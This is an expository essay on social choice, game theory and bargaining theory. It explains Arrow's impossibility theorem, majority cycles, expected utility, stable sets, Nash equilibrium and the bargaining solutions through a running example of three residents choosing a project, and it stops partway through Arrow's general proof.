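# Game Theory, Social Choice and Mechanism Design: What They Allow and Forbid in Combining Preferences into One Ethical Decision

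## What does it mean to turn many people's preferences into one decision?

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' differing views into a single judgement or decision. It began in eighteenth-century France as the mathematical study of elections and took its modern form around 1950, when economists applied similar reasoning to what makes one state of society better than another. Two related fields are game theory and mechanism design. Game theory studies situations in which several people each choose an action and each person's result depends on what all of them do. Mechanism design works in the opposite direction, starting from a desired result and looking for rules under which people pursuing their own ends would produce it. All three fields rely on proofs, and many of the best-known ones show that a few attractive requirements for a group decision cannot all be met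 at once.

In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) took the central question to be how anyone can reach "cogent aggregative judgments about the society" when its members differ so much in what they want and how they live. His examples of such judgements are that society prefers this to that, that society should choose this over that, and that this is socially right. These are different claims, though they sound similar, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

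### Rankings, profiles and rules

A town has one vacant lot and enough money for one project. Three residents, Ann, Ben and Cat, will decide between a park, a library and a clinic. They rank the options like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | park | library | clinic |
| Ben | library | clinic | park |
| Cat | clinic | park | library |

Each row is a preference ordering, one person's ranking of all the options. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow required such a ranking to be complete and transitive. Complete means that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitive means that someone who ranks the park at least as high as the library, and the library at least as high as the clinic, must rank the park at least as high as the clinic. Ties are allowed, though this example has none.

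An ordering holds very little information. It is ordinal, meaning that it ranks the options but doesn't show how far apart they are. Ann's row would look the same if she were almost as happy with the library as with the park, or if she thought anything but a park a disaster. The row also omits her reasons. Arrow distinguished a person's tastes, which concern their own consumption, from their values, which add general standards such as fairness. Cat's row is the same whether she puts the clinic first because she has asthma or because she thinks the town neglects its sick. Arrow held that values were what mattered for social choice, but he doubted that anyone could separate them cleanly from tastes, since people enjoy a neighbour's well-kept lawn much as they enjoy their own. He also did not think that logic could decide which preferences ought to count. A householder's objection to factory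 smoke on his own property has the same form as his distaste for other people's religion on another continent, so anyone who counts the first and excludes the second is making a value judgement.

The whole table is a profile, a list giving one preference ordering for each person. An aggregation rule is a function *f* that takes any admissible profile (*R*₁, …, *R*ₙ) of *n* people's orderings and returns a result *f*(*R*₁, …, *R*ₙ), which is either a social ranking or a chosen option. If the town knows in advance that certain rankings will never occur, profiles containing them need not count as admissible. The rule must give a result for every admissible profile, because the town adopts the rule before it knows what the residents want.

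According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), there are 13 ways to rank three options if ties are allowed, so three people can produce 13³ = 2,197 different combinations of rankings, called profiles. A rule that returns a social ranking must assign one of the 13 rankings to each profile. The number of possible rules has 2,448 digits, so nobody can check them one by one. Earlier writers picked out particular voting methods and studied their properties. Arrow instead wrote down the properties that a good rule ought to have and asked which rules had them.

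One such property is the Pareto principle, which requires society to prefer one option to another if everyone does. It is hard to dispute, and it settles some comparisons. Suppose we add a fourth option, leaving the lot empty, and all three residents put it last. The principle then ranks the empty lot below the park, the library and the clinic. It doesn't rank those three against each other, because the residents don't all agree on any pair of them. Most real disputes are like this. Arrow's example was a tax on a single commodity. Abolishing the tax and suitably compensating the losers might leave everyone better off, but many compensation schemes would do that, and society still needs some basis for choosing among them. He also saw no reason for a society to limit itself to changes that hurt nobody, unless it regards the status quo as sacred.

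### The majority cycle

An obvious method is to compare the options two at a time and let the majority decide each pair. Ann and Cat prefer the park to the library, so the park wins by 2 to 1. Ann and Ben prefer the library to the clinic, so the library wins by 2 to 1. But Ben and Cat prefer the clinic to the park, so the clinic wins by 2 to 1. This is inconsistent, because the park ought to beat the clinic if it beats the library and the library beats the clinic.

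Majorities prefer the park to the library, the library to the clinic, and the clinic to the park. This is called a majority cycle. Each resident's ordering is transitive, and the intransitivity appears only when the majority preferences are considered together. The cycle is a practical problem because, whatever the town builds, two out of three residents would have preferred the same alternative.

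The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and a leading figure of the French Enlightenment, published the discovery in 1785. His own example, which the mathematician Janet Heine Barnett, in *The French Connection* (2020), gives in English, is less tidy than the modern textbook version. It has 60 voters and three candidates:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 23 | A, B, C |
| 17 | B, C, A |
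| 2 | B, A, C |
| 10 | C, A, B |
| 8 | C, B, A |

Among 60 voters, A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. In an ordinary election, where each voter names a single favourite, A would win with 23 votes, although 35 voters prefer C to A.

Condorcet thought of voters as fallible judges trying to find the candidate who would truly serve the common good, so he took a contradiction among majorities as a sign that some of them were mistaken. He proposed accepting the best-supported comparisons first and disregarding the weakest. In his example, that means keeping B over C and C over A, dropping A over B, and electing B. Barnett notes that Condorcet's instructions for larger elections are so obscure that scholars still had to guess at his meaning two centuries later. This remedy would not help Ann, Ben and Cat, because all three of their majorities are 2 to 1, so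 there is no weakest one to disregard.

Many committees never notice a cycle because they do not vote on every pair. They vote on two proposals, discard the loser and put the winner up against the next proposal. When three options form a cycle, the one left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever writes the agenda decides the outcome. If the town votes first on park against library, the park wins and then loses to the clinic. If it starts with library against clinic, the park wins in the end, and if it starts with clinic against park, the library does. Arrow thought this pattern had appeared in the American Congress shortly before he wrote, in proposals on federal aid to schools, where the options were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and church schools.

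Whether a cycle occurs depends on the profile. If Cat still ranked the clinic first but put the library above the park, the library would beat both of its rivals. A town could safely use pairwise majority voting if it knew that a profile with a cycle would never arise. But if it has to adopt a rule before learning people's preferences, it cannot know this, and pairwise majority voting will sometimes fail to produce a ranking.

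### Judging, voting and predicting

Suppose somebody now asks what the town should do about the lot. They might be asking for an ethical judgement about which outcome is best. Whoever answers can consider anything morally relevant, such as how far away the nearest doctor is, who already has a garden, or whether the town once promised Ben's neighbours a library. One person can answer this question alone, before anyone has voted.

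It might instead be a question about procedure, namely how the residents should settle the matter given that they will go on disagreeing. It then matters whether the method treats the voters as equals and whether the losers can accept it. One person can answer the two questions differently. Suppose the park drops out, the town votes between the library and the clinic, and Cat votes for the clinic and loses. She can still believe that the clinic would be better for the town while believing that the town ought now to build the library. These beliefs are consistent because the first is about the buildings and the second is about how people who disagree should decide.

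A forecast is different again. In the earlier agenda, the park faces the library, and the winner faces the clinic. If everybody votes according to their true ranking, the clinic wins, which is the worst result for Ann. Ann can foresee this and vote for the library in the first round. The library then beats the park by 2 to 1, and she and Ben vote for it over the clinic. Ann gets her second choice, and Cat can't prevent it. So the rule applied to people's true rankings selects the clinic, while the predicted outcome with voters who look ahead is the library. Neither result settles which building would be best.

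People run these different tasks together partly because the mathematics looks the same. Joshua Cohen points out in *Social Choice*, a set of lecture notes from 2004, that a social ranking can be a standard that officials and citizens use to assess policies, or it can be the outcome of an institution such as an election or a market. The same function *f* serves for both. Arrow moves between the two readings in his paper. He calls the rule a "social welfare function" and presents it as a restatement of earlier work on judgements of welfare, but he defends one of its conditions with an example of a candidate who dies after the voters have filed their ballots.

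Sen also gives a historical reason why evaluation came to look like an election. The economists who followed Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, judged policies by the total welfare they produced and had no particular interest in voting. Adding up welfare requires interpersonal comparison, which means comparing one person's welfare, or gain in welfare, with another's. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins and others persuaded most economists that such comparisons had no scientific basis. Without them, the ethical judge had only each person's ranking of the options, which is the same information a ballot contains.

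A theorem applies to any rule that meets its conditions, and whether a rule should meet them depends on what the rule is for. For example, using only people's rankings of the options is fairly easy to defend in a voting method, since officials can count ballots but can't measure how happy each outcome would make people. It is much harder to defend in an ethical evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* cites Sen's argument that a planner ranking social alternatives may need to know how well off people are compared with one another. A proof that rankings alone are not enough could therefore be a problem for someone designing a ballot, but only a reason for a moral philosopher to seek more information.

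The tasks also differ in whether they require a transitive social ranking. "Better than" seems to be transitive, so someone who judges the park better than the library, the library better than the clinic and the clinic better than the park has made a mistake somewhere. It is not obvious that an institution must meet the same requirement. The economist James Buchanan argued in the 1950s that consistency over time is no virtue in a democratic process. In Cohen's account of the argument, consistency favours entrenched majorities over shifting coalitions and discourages a society from trying one compromise and then another. Arrow later answered that without transitivity the outcome can depend on the path taken to it. The example of the town's agenda supports his answer, but Buchanan's objection still has some force against anyone who applies a requirement from ethics to elections without arguing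 for it.

Results about lying apply more narrowly. They matter a great deal to a town that must rely on what Ann reports, but they don't limit an observer who already knows what she wants and is only asking what would be best. A proof that self-interested people will reach a certain outcome is also no evidence that the outcome is good.

### Who asked what

In a 1944 book, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern asked how rational people should act when each person's result depends on what the others choose, and what numbers could represent a person's preferences among gambles. Arrow asked whether any aggregation rule could turn every profile of individual rankings into a social ranking while meeting a few mild conditions, and proved that none could. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage asked what pattern a person's choices must follow for an observer to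 infer both how likely the person thinks each event is and how much he or she values each result. Sen asked how a society could respect people's rights over their own affairs while giving due weight to everyone's preferences, and what it would need to know besides rankings to judge well. From the 1960s onward, Leonid Hurwicz and later mechanism designers asked which ethical goals a group can reach when its members alone know their own preferences and will reveal them only if they benefit from doing so.

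## What did von Neumann's game theory contribute, and where does it leave the outcome open?

Ann's first-round vote for the library was a move in a game, since it helped her only if the others voted as she expected. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern explained why such problems needed new mathematics by contrasting them with Robinson Crusoe's. Crusoe controls everything that affects him except accidents such as the weather, which he can handle with probabilities. He only has to maximize one quantity, even if the calculation is long. A member of a society must also reckon with other people, who each want the best result for themselves and are trying to anticipate him.

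They thought the moral slogan "the greatest possible good for the greatest possible number" ignored this difficulty. Taken literally, it tells us to maximise two things at once, which is usually impossible. They compared it to telling a firm to seek both the highest prices and the highest turnover. They wrote that anyone who has a weighted average in mind should state it. They proposed no weights themselves and instead asked what people with conflicting interests would do.

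### Zero-sum games

A strategy is a complete plan, covering every situation that a player might face in the game. The players' strategies together determine the outcome, or the odds of each outcome if chance plays a part. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. In a two-person zero-sum game the two payoffs always add up to zero, so whatever one player wins the other loses. Here is an example, in which the numbers are the amounts that Column pays to Row:

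| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 |
| Bottom | −2 | 1 |

Row picks Top or Bottom while Column simultaneously picks Left or Right. Row can lose at most 1 with Top and at most 2 with Bottom, so the best he can guarantee with a fixed choice is −1. The best Column can guarantee with a fixed choice is to lose no more than 1, by choosing Right. That leaves a gap between −1 and 1, and trying to outguess the other player doesn't close it. Column's best reply to Top is Right, Row's best reply to Right is Bottom, Column's best reply to Bottom is Left, and Row's best reply to Left is Top again.

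Row can do better by choosing at random. A mixed strategy gives a probability to each of a player's original strategies, which game theorists call pure strategies. If Row plays Top with probability *p*, his average payoff is 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2 against Left and −*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 2*p* against Right. Raising *p* helps him against Left and hurts him against Right, so his guaranteed average is highest where the two are equal. This happens at *p* = 3/7, where both are 1/7. The same calculation for Column shows that if she plays Left with probability 2/7, Row averages 1/7 whether he plays Top or Bottom. Row can guarantee himself an average of at least 1/7, and Column can guarantee that he averages no more.

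The minimax theorem, which von Neumann (1928) proved in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, shows that the two guarantees always meet in this way. Let *E*(*p*, *q*) be Row's average payoff when Row uses the mixed strategy *p* and Column uses *q*. Then in every two-person zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies,

max over *p* of min over *q* of *E*(*p*, *q*) = min over *q* of max over *p* of *E*(*p*, *q*).

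The left side is the most that Row can guarantee himself, and the right side is the least to which Column can hold him. The two are equal, and this amount is the value of the game. The mathematician Émile Borel had already studied mixed strategies, and Maurice Fréchet later argued that Borel deserved the credit for founding game theory. As the economist Mikio Nakayama recounts in *The Dawn of Modern Theory of Games*, von Neumann based his reply on Borel's failure to anticipate this equality.

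The theorem gives a player a safe strategy, though not always the most profitable one. In the example, Row's mix earns only 1/7 on average even if Column plays foolishly. *Games and Decisions* (Luce and Raiffa, 1957), a critical survey of the field, makes the same point about matching pennies, where a player who shows heads half the time only breaks even on average, even against an opponent who shows heads too often and could be exploited. Zero-sum games also give an ethical judge little basis for choosing between outcomes. Any change that helps one player hurts the other, so the Pareto principle never rules out an outcome. The payoffs in the table determine Row's 1/7, regardless of what he deserves.

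### Putting numbers on preferences

These calculations compared averages, and it isn't obvious that a rational person should care about them. If the payoffs are in dollars, someone with only two dollars left might well refuse a gamble that wins 1/7 of a dollar on average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted to express payoffs in numbers such that a person always prefers the prospect with the higher average. They showed how to obtain such numbers from the person's preferences among lotteries, which are prospects that yield various results with known probabilities.

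Write *pA* + (1 − *p*)*B* for a lottery that gives *A* with probability *p* and *B* otherwise. In their modern form, the axioms are:

- Ordering: the person can rank any two lotteries, with ties allowed, and the ranking is transitive.
- Continuity: if the person prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, then for some probability *p* the lottery *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* is exactly as good as *B*.
- Independence: *A* is at least as good as *B* if and only if *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* is at least as good as *pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*, for every *C* and every *p* above zero.

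The last axiom concerns one person's attitude to lotteries and is unrelated to Arrow's independence condition, which limits what a social ranking may depend on. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list the axiom separately. Their axioms combine utilities instead of prizes, so equally good prizes are interchangeable from the start. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash stated this assumption explicitly for equally desirable prospects.

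According to the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a function *u* such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of *u*. In symbols, *u*(*pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*) = *p* · *u*(*A*) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*B*). Any other function that represents the same preferences in this way has the form *a* · *u* + *b*, where *a* is positive.

Suppose Ann ranks the park first, the library second and the clinic last. To measure her utilities, we set the park at 1 and the clinic at 0. We then offer her a choice between the library for certain and a lottery that gives her the park with probability *p* and the clinic with probability 1 − *p*. She takes the lottery when *p* is close to 1 and the library when *p* is close to 0. If she is indifferent at *p* = 0.8, the library has a utility of 0.8. If she thought the library was almost as bad as the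 clinic, she might be indifferent at 0.1. The lottery thus provides cardinal information that her ranking leaves out.

The proof generalises this procedure. We assign the best result a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, every other result is exactly as good as some lottery between those two, and its utility is the probability of the best result in that lottery. By independence, we can then replace each prize in a complicated lottery with its equivalent lottery. This leaves a simple lottery between the best and worst results, in which the probability of the best is the expected utility of the original lottery. The person prefers whichever lottery gives the better chance of the best result.

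The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If we multiply Ann's utilities by 50 and add 10, the park, library and clinic get 60, 50 and 10. Her choices stay the same, since an 80% chance of 60 and a 20% chance of 10 still average 50, the library's utility. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise have different zeros and different degrees, but a temperature rise that is twice as large as another in Celsius is also twice as large in Fahrenheit. For Ann, the step from clinic to library is four times the step from library to park on either utility scale.

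But her 60 can't be meaningfully compared with a 1 on Ben's scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stressed that they had found no basis for comparing utilities between people. If a planner simply added up everyone's utilities, anyone could change the planner's decision by multiplying Ann's numbers by a hundred, without changing her preferences. The economist John Harsanyi later used these utilities to argue for adding up welfare, but he needed further assumptions.

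Von Neumann and Morgenstern also discussed weaknesses in their own axioms. They conceded that a person may be unable to rank every pair of prospects, and thought that dropping this requirement would lead to a more complicated utility with several dimensions. They asked whether some people enjoy or dislike the act of gambling, which an expected value would seem to leave out. They answered that they had practically defined utility as the thing for which taking expected values is legitimate. This reply is fair if the aim is to describe choices under risk, but weaker if 0.8 is taken to measure how much good the library would do Ann, because she might have asked for such favourable odds out of caution.

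### Three people and a dollar

With three players, groups can form. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat have a dollar to divide by majority vote, and each wants as much of it as possible. Any two of them can impose a division on the third. Von Neumann and Morgenstern say that one division dominates another if some group can enforce it and everyone in that group gets more from it.

A majority can always vote to change the division in this game, because somebody must be getting part of the dollar. If Cat is getting *c*, Ann and Ben can vote to take it and add *c*/2 to each of their own shares. These votes can also form a majority cycle. With shares listed in the order Ann, Ben, Cat, Ben and Cat prefer (0, 2/3, 1/3) to (2/3, 1/3, 0), Cat and Ann prefer (1/3, 0, 2/3) to that, and Ann and Ben then prefer to return to (2/3, 1/3, 0). Each step gives both partners another third of a dollar. The cycle needs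 no unusual combination of tastes here, because all three simply want money.

The core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on for all its members. If *v*(*S*) is the amount that a group *S* can secure for itself, a division is in the core when the members of every group *S* together receive at least *v*(*S*). In the dollar game each pair can secure the whole dollar, so each pair would have to receive at least 1. Adding these three requirements counts every person twice, so the three shares would have to total at least 1.5. There is only one dollar, so the core is empty. Luce and Raiffa show that the core is also empty in every other constant-sum game in which people can gain by forming groups. If the voting rule instead required unanimous consent, and nobody received anything without it, no group smaller than all three could secure any money. Every division of the dollar would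 then be in the core, including the one that gives Ann everything.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own solution was a set of divisions that is stable as a whole. In a stable set, no member dominates another member, and every division outside the set is dominated by some member. For the dollar game they gave three half-and-half divisions:

(1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2).

None of these divisions dominates another, because moving between any two of them benefits only one person, and one person can't enforce anything. In every other division, at least two people get less than half, so two of them can form a majority and take half each.

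A player can still attack a division within the set. If Ann and Ben have agreed on (1/2, 1/2, 0), Cat can tempt Ben with (0, 3/4, 1/4). But that division is outside the set, and Ann can reply by offering Cat (1/2, 0, 1/2), which leaves Ben with nothing instead of his original half. Luce and Raiffa remark that fear of this result might keep Ben loyal, although the formal definition doesn't take it into account. Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted a stable set as an accepted "standard of behavior" in a society. Here the standard would be that partners share equally, but it doesn't settle who the partners will be.

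The same game has other stable sets, some much less attractive. Nakayama describes a kind in which two players collude and discriminate against the third. For example, Cat might always get ten cents while Ann and Ben divide the other ninety in any way. No division in this set dominates another, since Ann can gain only at Ben's expense and Cat's share never changes. If somebody proposes more than ten cents for Cat, Ann and Ben can both do better by returning to the convention. If somebody proposes less, Cat can find a partner who also gains from returning to it. Cat's fixed share could be anything from nothing to just under fifty cents. Von Neumann and Morgenstern accepted this variety and thought it realistic, since different established orders can exist under the same physical conditions.

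Von Neumann and Morgenstern accepted that a game could have many stable sets, but they wrote that the theory would need fundamental change if any game had none. They had no general proof that this could not happen. The mathematician William Lucas settled the question in *The Proof That a Game May Not Have a Solution* (1968), which presents a ten-person game with no stable set. The theory can therefore offer many standards of behaviour for one game and none for another.

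### Nash equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, removed coalitions from the theory and assumed that each player acts independently. His equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can get a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy. He proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one such equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

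His proof starts from any list of mixed strategies. For each player, it raises the probability of every pure strategy that would do better than the player's current mix, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Because this adjustment is continuous, a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer implies that it leaves at least one list unchanged. Each player's mix includes some pure strategy that does no better than the mix as a whole, so the adjustment doesn't raise that strategy's probability. If it raised the probability of any other strategy, rescaling would reduce this one's share and the list would change. So at an unchanged list, nobody has a better strategy available.

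The minimax theorem follows from this result. At an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, Row can't raise the payoff by changing strategy alone, and Column can't lower it, so each player's equilibrium strategy guarantees that payoff.

An equilibrium can nevertheless be bad for everyone in it. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, whose name comes from a story about two suspects whom a prosecutor questions separately. Luce and Raiffa use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

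| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5, 5 | −4, 6 |
| Defect | 6, −4 | −3, −3 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 6 by defecting and 5 by cooperating. If the other player defects, the player gets −3 by defecting and −4 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better in either case, so in the only equilibrium both players defect and get −3, although both would get 5 if they cooperated. Because both prefer the cooperative outcome, an aggregation rule that satisfies the Pareto principle could never rank the equilibrium above mutual cooperation.

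Luce and Raiffa gave the example of a market with many wheat farmers. Each does better by producing as much as possible, whatever the others do, but when they all do so the price falls and they all fare poorly. "There should be a law against such games!" they wrote, noting that governments sometimes pass one. They added that consumers may be better off if the farmers fail to cooperate. The equilibrium is worse than cooperation for every player, but an ethical judge also has to consider people who are affected by the outcome and aren't players.

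Repeating the game complicates the prediction. If both players know that there will be exactly 100 rounds, they have no reason to cooperate in the last one, so they have none in the 99th either, and so on back to the first. In every equilibrium they defect throughout, and each gets a total of −300 instead of the 500 they would get by cooperating. Luce and Raiffa accepted the mathematics but said they would not play that way themselves and expected most intelligent people to reach an unspoken understanding. In the early 1950s Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two people play such a game 100 times, and, as Nakayama reports, the results did not seem to support the equilibrium. Nash replied that repetition had turned it into a different game and that ordinary people would find the backward reasoning hard to carry out.

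If the players don't know when the game will end, cooperation can be an equilibrium. Suppose each round leads to another with probability *p*, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Cooperating throughout yields an average total payoff of 5/(1 − *p*), while defecting at once yields 6 − 3*p*/(1 − *p*). With these payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium whenever *p* is at least 1/9. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and Nash's definition gives no way to choose between them.

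In other games the players disagree about which equilibrium is better. In one of Luce and Raiffa's examples, two people must choose between the same two options. If both choose the first, their payoffs are 2 and 1. If both choose the second, the payoffs are 1 and 2. If they choose differently, each gets −1. Both outcomes in which the players choose the same option are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses their own favourite with probability 3/5. This treats the two players alike, but it gives each an average of only 1/5, which is worse for both than either of the other equilibria. If they could make a binding deal, they could toss a coin to decide which option both will choose, and each could expect 1.5.

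### Nash's bargaining solution

Nash's earlier paper, *The Bargaining Problem*, was about deals of this kind. Two people can reach any of a set of agreements, and each agreement gives them a pair of utilities (*u*₁, *u*₂). If they fail to agree, they get the utilities (*d*₁, *d*₂), called the disagreement point. They may also agree on a lottery, so the set of possible utility pairs has no dents or holes. Nash looked for a rule that would select one pair from every such set, and he required four things of it:

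- There is no other available agreement that both people would prefer.
- If the set and the disagreement point are the same from both people's positions, both get the same utility.
- If some agreements become unavailable but the selected one is still there, the rule still selects it.
- Changing the zero or the unit of either person's utility scale makes no difference to the agreement.

He built the last requirement into his use of utility and stated the other three as axioms. Only one rule satisfies all of them. It selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains,

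(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂).

The proof uses scales on which the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). No available pair can then have a sum greater than 2, because some lottery between such a pair and (1, 1) would give a product above 1, the maximum. The set therefore fits inside a larger symmetrical set that has no pair with a sum above 2. In the larger set, (1, 1) is the only choice that meets the first two requirements. Removing agreements other than (1, 1) from the larger set gives the original set, so by the third requirement (1, 1) must be the choice there as well.

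In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter goods without money. Under Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which would raise the sum from 17 to 18 but lower the product to 56. If all of Jack's utilities were multiplied by ten, the sum would instead be larger with the ball in the deal, at 62 compared with 54 without it. The product is larger with the ball in the deal on both scales, which is why Nash's rule needs no interpersonal comparison of utility.

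The disagreement point strongly affects the result. Suppose Ann and Ben can share $100 if they agree, and utility for each is money. If both get nothing without a deal, Nash's rule gives them $50 each. If Ann would have $40 without a deal and Ben nothing, the rule maximises (*x* − 40)(100 − *x*), where *x* is Ann's share, and gives her $70. Each then gets $30 more than they would have had without a deal. The rule would give the same answer whether Ann's $40 came from savings or from something she had stolen from Ben.

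Caution also costs a bargainer money. Suppose again that neither gets anything without a deal, but Ben's utility is now the square root of his money, so he would accept a sure $25 instead of a 50% chance of $100. The rule then gives him about $33 and Ann about $67. If Ben is cautious because he is poor, this is a strange idea of fairness, though it may well be what happens when a poor person bargains with a rich one.

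Nash described his solution both as what each person should rationally expect and as a "fair bargain", which are different claims. He defended the symmetry requirement by assuming that the two people have equal bargaining skill. That assumption makes sense in a forecast, but it doesn't explain why skill should affect what anyone deserves.

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky showed that a different set of four axioms also leads to exactly one solution, which gives both people the same fraction of the most each could have gained. Suppose Ann and Ben again share $100 and value money equally, but a regulation prevents Ben from accepting more than $50. Nash's rule still divides the money equally, because the regulation removes only agreements the rule would not have selected. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule divides it in proportion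 to Ann's maximum of $100 and Ben's of $50, so she gets about $67 and he gets about $33. Either answer is defensible. Nash's third requirement is plausible if options that nobody would have chosen should have no influence, but much less so if a person's best possible result is a reasonable basis for a claim.

### Stable outcomes and right outcomes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted their theory to find "where the equilibrium of forces lies", not to decide such questions. In their view, any principles about what ought to happen were necessarily arbitrary. They argued that people defend a social principle by appealing either to its stability or to a vaguer notion of desirability, usually to do with distribution. They believed that mathematics could make arguments about stability precise and that there was little to say about desirability.

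The dollar game gives good reason to doubt that stability can replace the second kind of argument. If the three players have equal claims, most people would probably call a third each the fair division. But any two players can overturn it, and it isn't in the half-and-half stable set, where every division leaves someone with nothing. The set that always gives Cat ten cents is also stable. Someone who objects to Cat's treatment has to appeal to equality, need or desert, and none of these is part of the definition of a stable set.

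The theory is still useful to an ethical judge because it shows that a majority will have a motive to undo the equal division if it is put to a vote. The three players could prevent this by fixing equal shares in advance and not allowing a vote on them. Mechanism design takes such motives into account, but it too needs someone to choose the result the rules should aim for.

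## Why can no rule turn every set of rankings into one social ranking?

Mechanism design needs a target, and people's existing rankings are the obvious place to look for one. Pairwise majority voting can't always turn those rankings into a target, because majorities can form a cycle, as those of Ann, Ben and Cat do. Arrow proved that no rule that meets a short list of conditions can always do it either. In a footnote, he compared this result to von Neumann and Morgenstern's games, where domination between outcomes can also form a cycle.

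### Five conditions

Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn a profile of *n* people's rankings into a social ranking. Economists now usually state the conditions as follows, where "prefers" always means a strict preference and never a tie:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile of complete and transitive rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, with ties allowed.
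- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers *x* to *y*, society prefers *x* to *y*.
- Independence: if each person ranks *x* against *y* the same way in two profiles, society ranks *x* against *y* the same way in both.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preference for any *x* over any *y* is always society's preference too, whatever everyone else prefers.

Arrow required an unrestricted domain because a society may have to adopt its rule before it knows what its members want. A rule that gives an answer only when more than half the residents have the same ranking would break this condition. Arrow did not think the condition was always appropriate. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are dividing a pie, and we know that each cares only about the size of his own piece. The rule then doesn't have to cover rankings in which someone prefers a smaller piece.

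Arrow defended social ordering, a requirement that pairwise majority voting can violate, as part of what it means for a society to choose rationally. He admitted that people might dispute it, but he thought dropping it would have such radical consequences that it was worth finding out what followed from keeping it.

He thought weak Pareto was beyond debate, except for someone who believed in "systematically denying people whatever they want". A society that ranks everything by a fixed religious code violates this condition, because its ranking stays the same even if every member would prefer the reverse. In the 1950 paper, Arrow derived the condition from independence and two others instead of assuming it. The first requires that an option never fall in the social ranking because somebody has raised it in their own, and the second that no comparison between two options be settled in advance.

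Critics have attacked the independence condition most. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking, violates it. Suppose the town is also considering leaving the lot empty. A first place earns 4 points, a second 3, a third 2 and a last place 1. Ann ranks the park first, then the library, the clinic and the empty lot. Ben and Cat both rank the library first, then the park, the clinic and the empty lot. The library beats the park by 11 points to 10. If Ann moves the library to the bottom of her list, it drops to 9 points and the park wins, although all three residents still rank the park against the library as they did before.

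Arrow argued that preferences for unavailable options should not affect a choice among available ones. One of his examples was a candidate who dies after the voters have filed their ballots. Another was a society that has shared out bread and wine, giving the wine-lovers more wine and less bread. If an accident then destroys all the wine, Arrow thought, the wine-lovers' tastes should not entitle them to more than an equal share of the bread. In the 1963 edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values*, he added that we have no way to observe preferences among options that are not feasible.

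These are good reasons for ignoring options that are unavailable, but the condition also excludes information about available ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Gerry Mackie's version of this objection, which uses the American presidential election of 2000. Under Arrow's condition, the social ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore can't depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader, even though Nader was on the ballot and voters' opinions of him were as easy to observe as their opinions of the other two.

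Arrow included non-dictatorship because he was looking for a collective method, and in a dictatorship only one person's will counts. A rule that copies Ann's ranking breaks this condition. So does a rule that follows Ann whenever she has a preference and lets Ben decide when she is indifferent.

According to Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three options and finitely many people. With only two options and at least two people, majority voting meets them all.

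### A contradiction with two people

Arrow's 1950 proof covers two people and three options, and part of it illustrates the difficulty. Suppose Ann and Ben are the town's only residents, and the town tries to be fair by treating every disagreement between them as a tie. Ann ranks the park first, then the library, then the clinic. Ben ranks the clinic first, then the park, then the library.

Both prefer the park to the library, so the town must too. They disagree about the library and the clinic, and about the park and the clinic, so the clinic ties with both. But if the park and the library each tie with the clinic, they must tie with each other, which contradicts the town's preference for the park.

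The rule must therefore follow somebody's preference in at least one disagreement. The rest of the proof shows that if the rule follows a person's preference in one disagreement, it must follow that person's preference in all of them.

### The general proof

For any number of people, we need to keep track of groups. A group is decisive for the park over the library if society prefers the park whenever every member of the group does, whatever anyone else prefers. If this holds for every option over every other, we just call the group decisive.

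The proof starts from a weaker property, which *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) credits to Sen. A group is almost decisive for the park over the library if society prefers the park whenever every member prefers the park and everyone else prefers the library. If the group gets its way in one such profile, it is almost decisive, because independence requires the rule to rank the two options the same way whenever people divide over them in the same way.

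The park, the library and the clinic can stand for any three options. If there are others, we can put them at the bottom of everyone's ranking in the profiles below. Independence ensures that their position doesn't affect the social ranking of these three.

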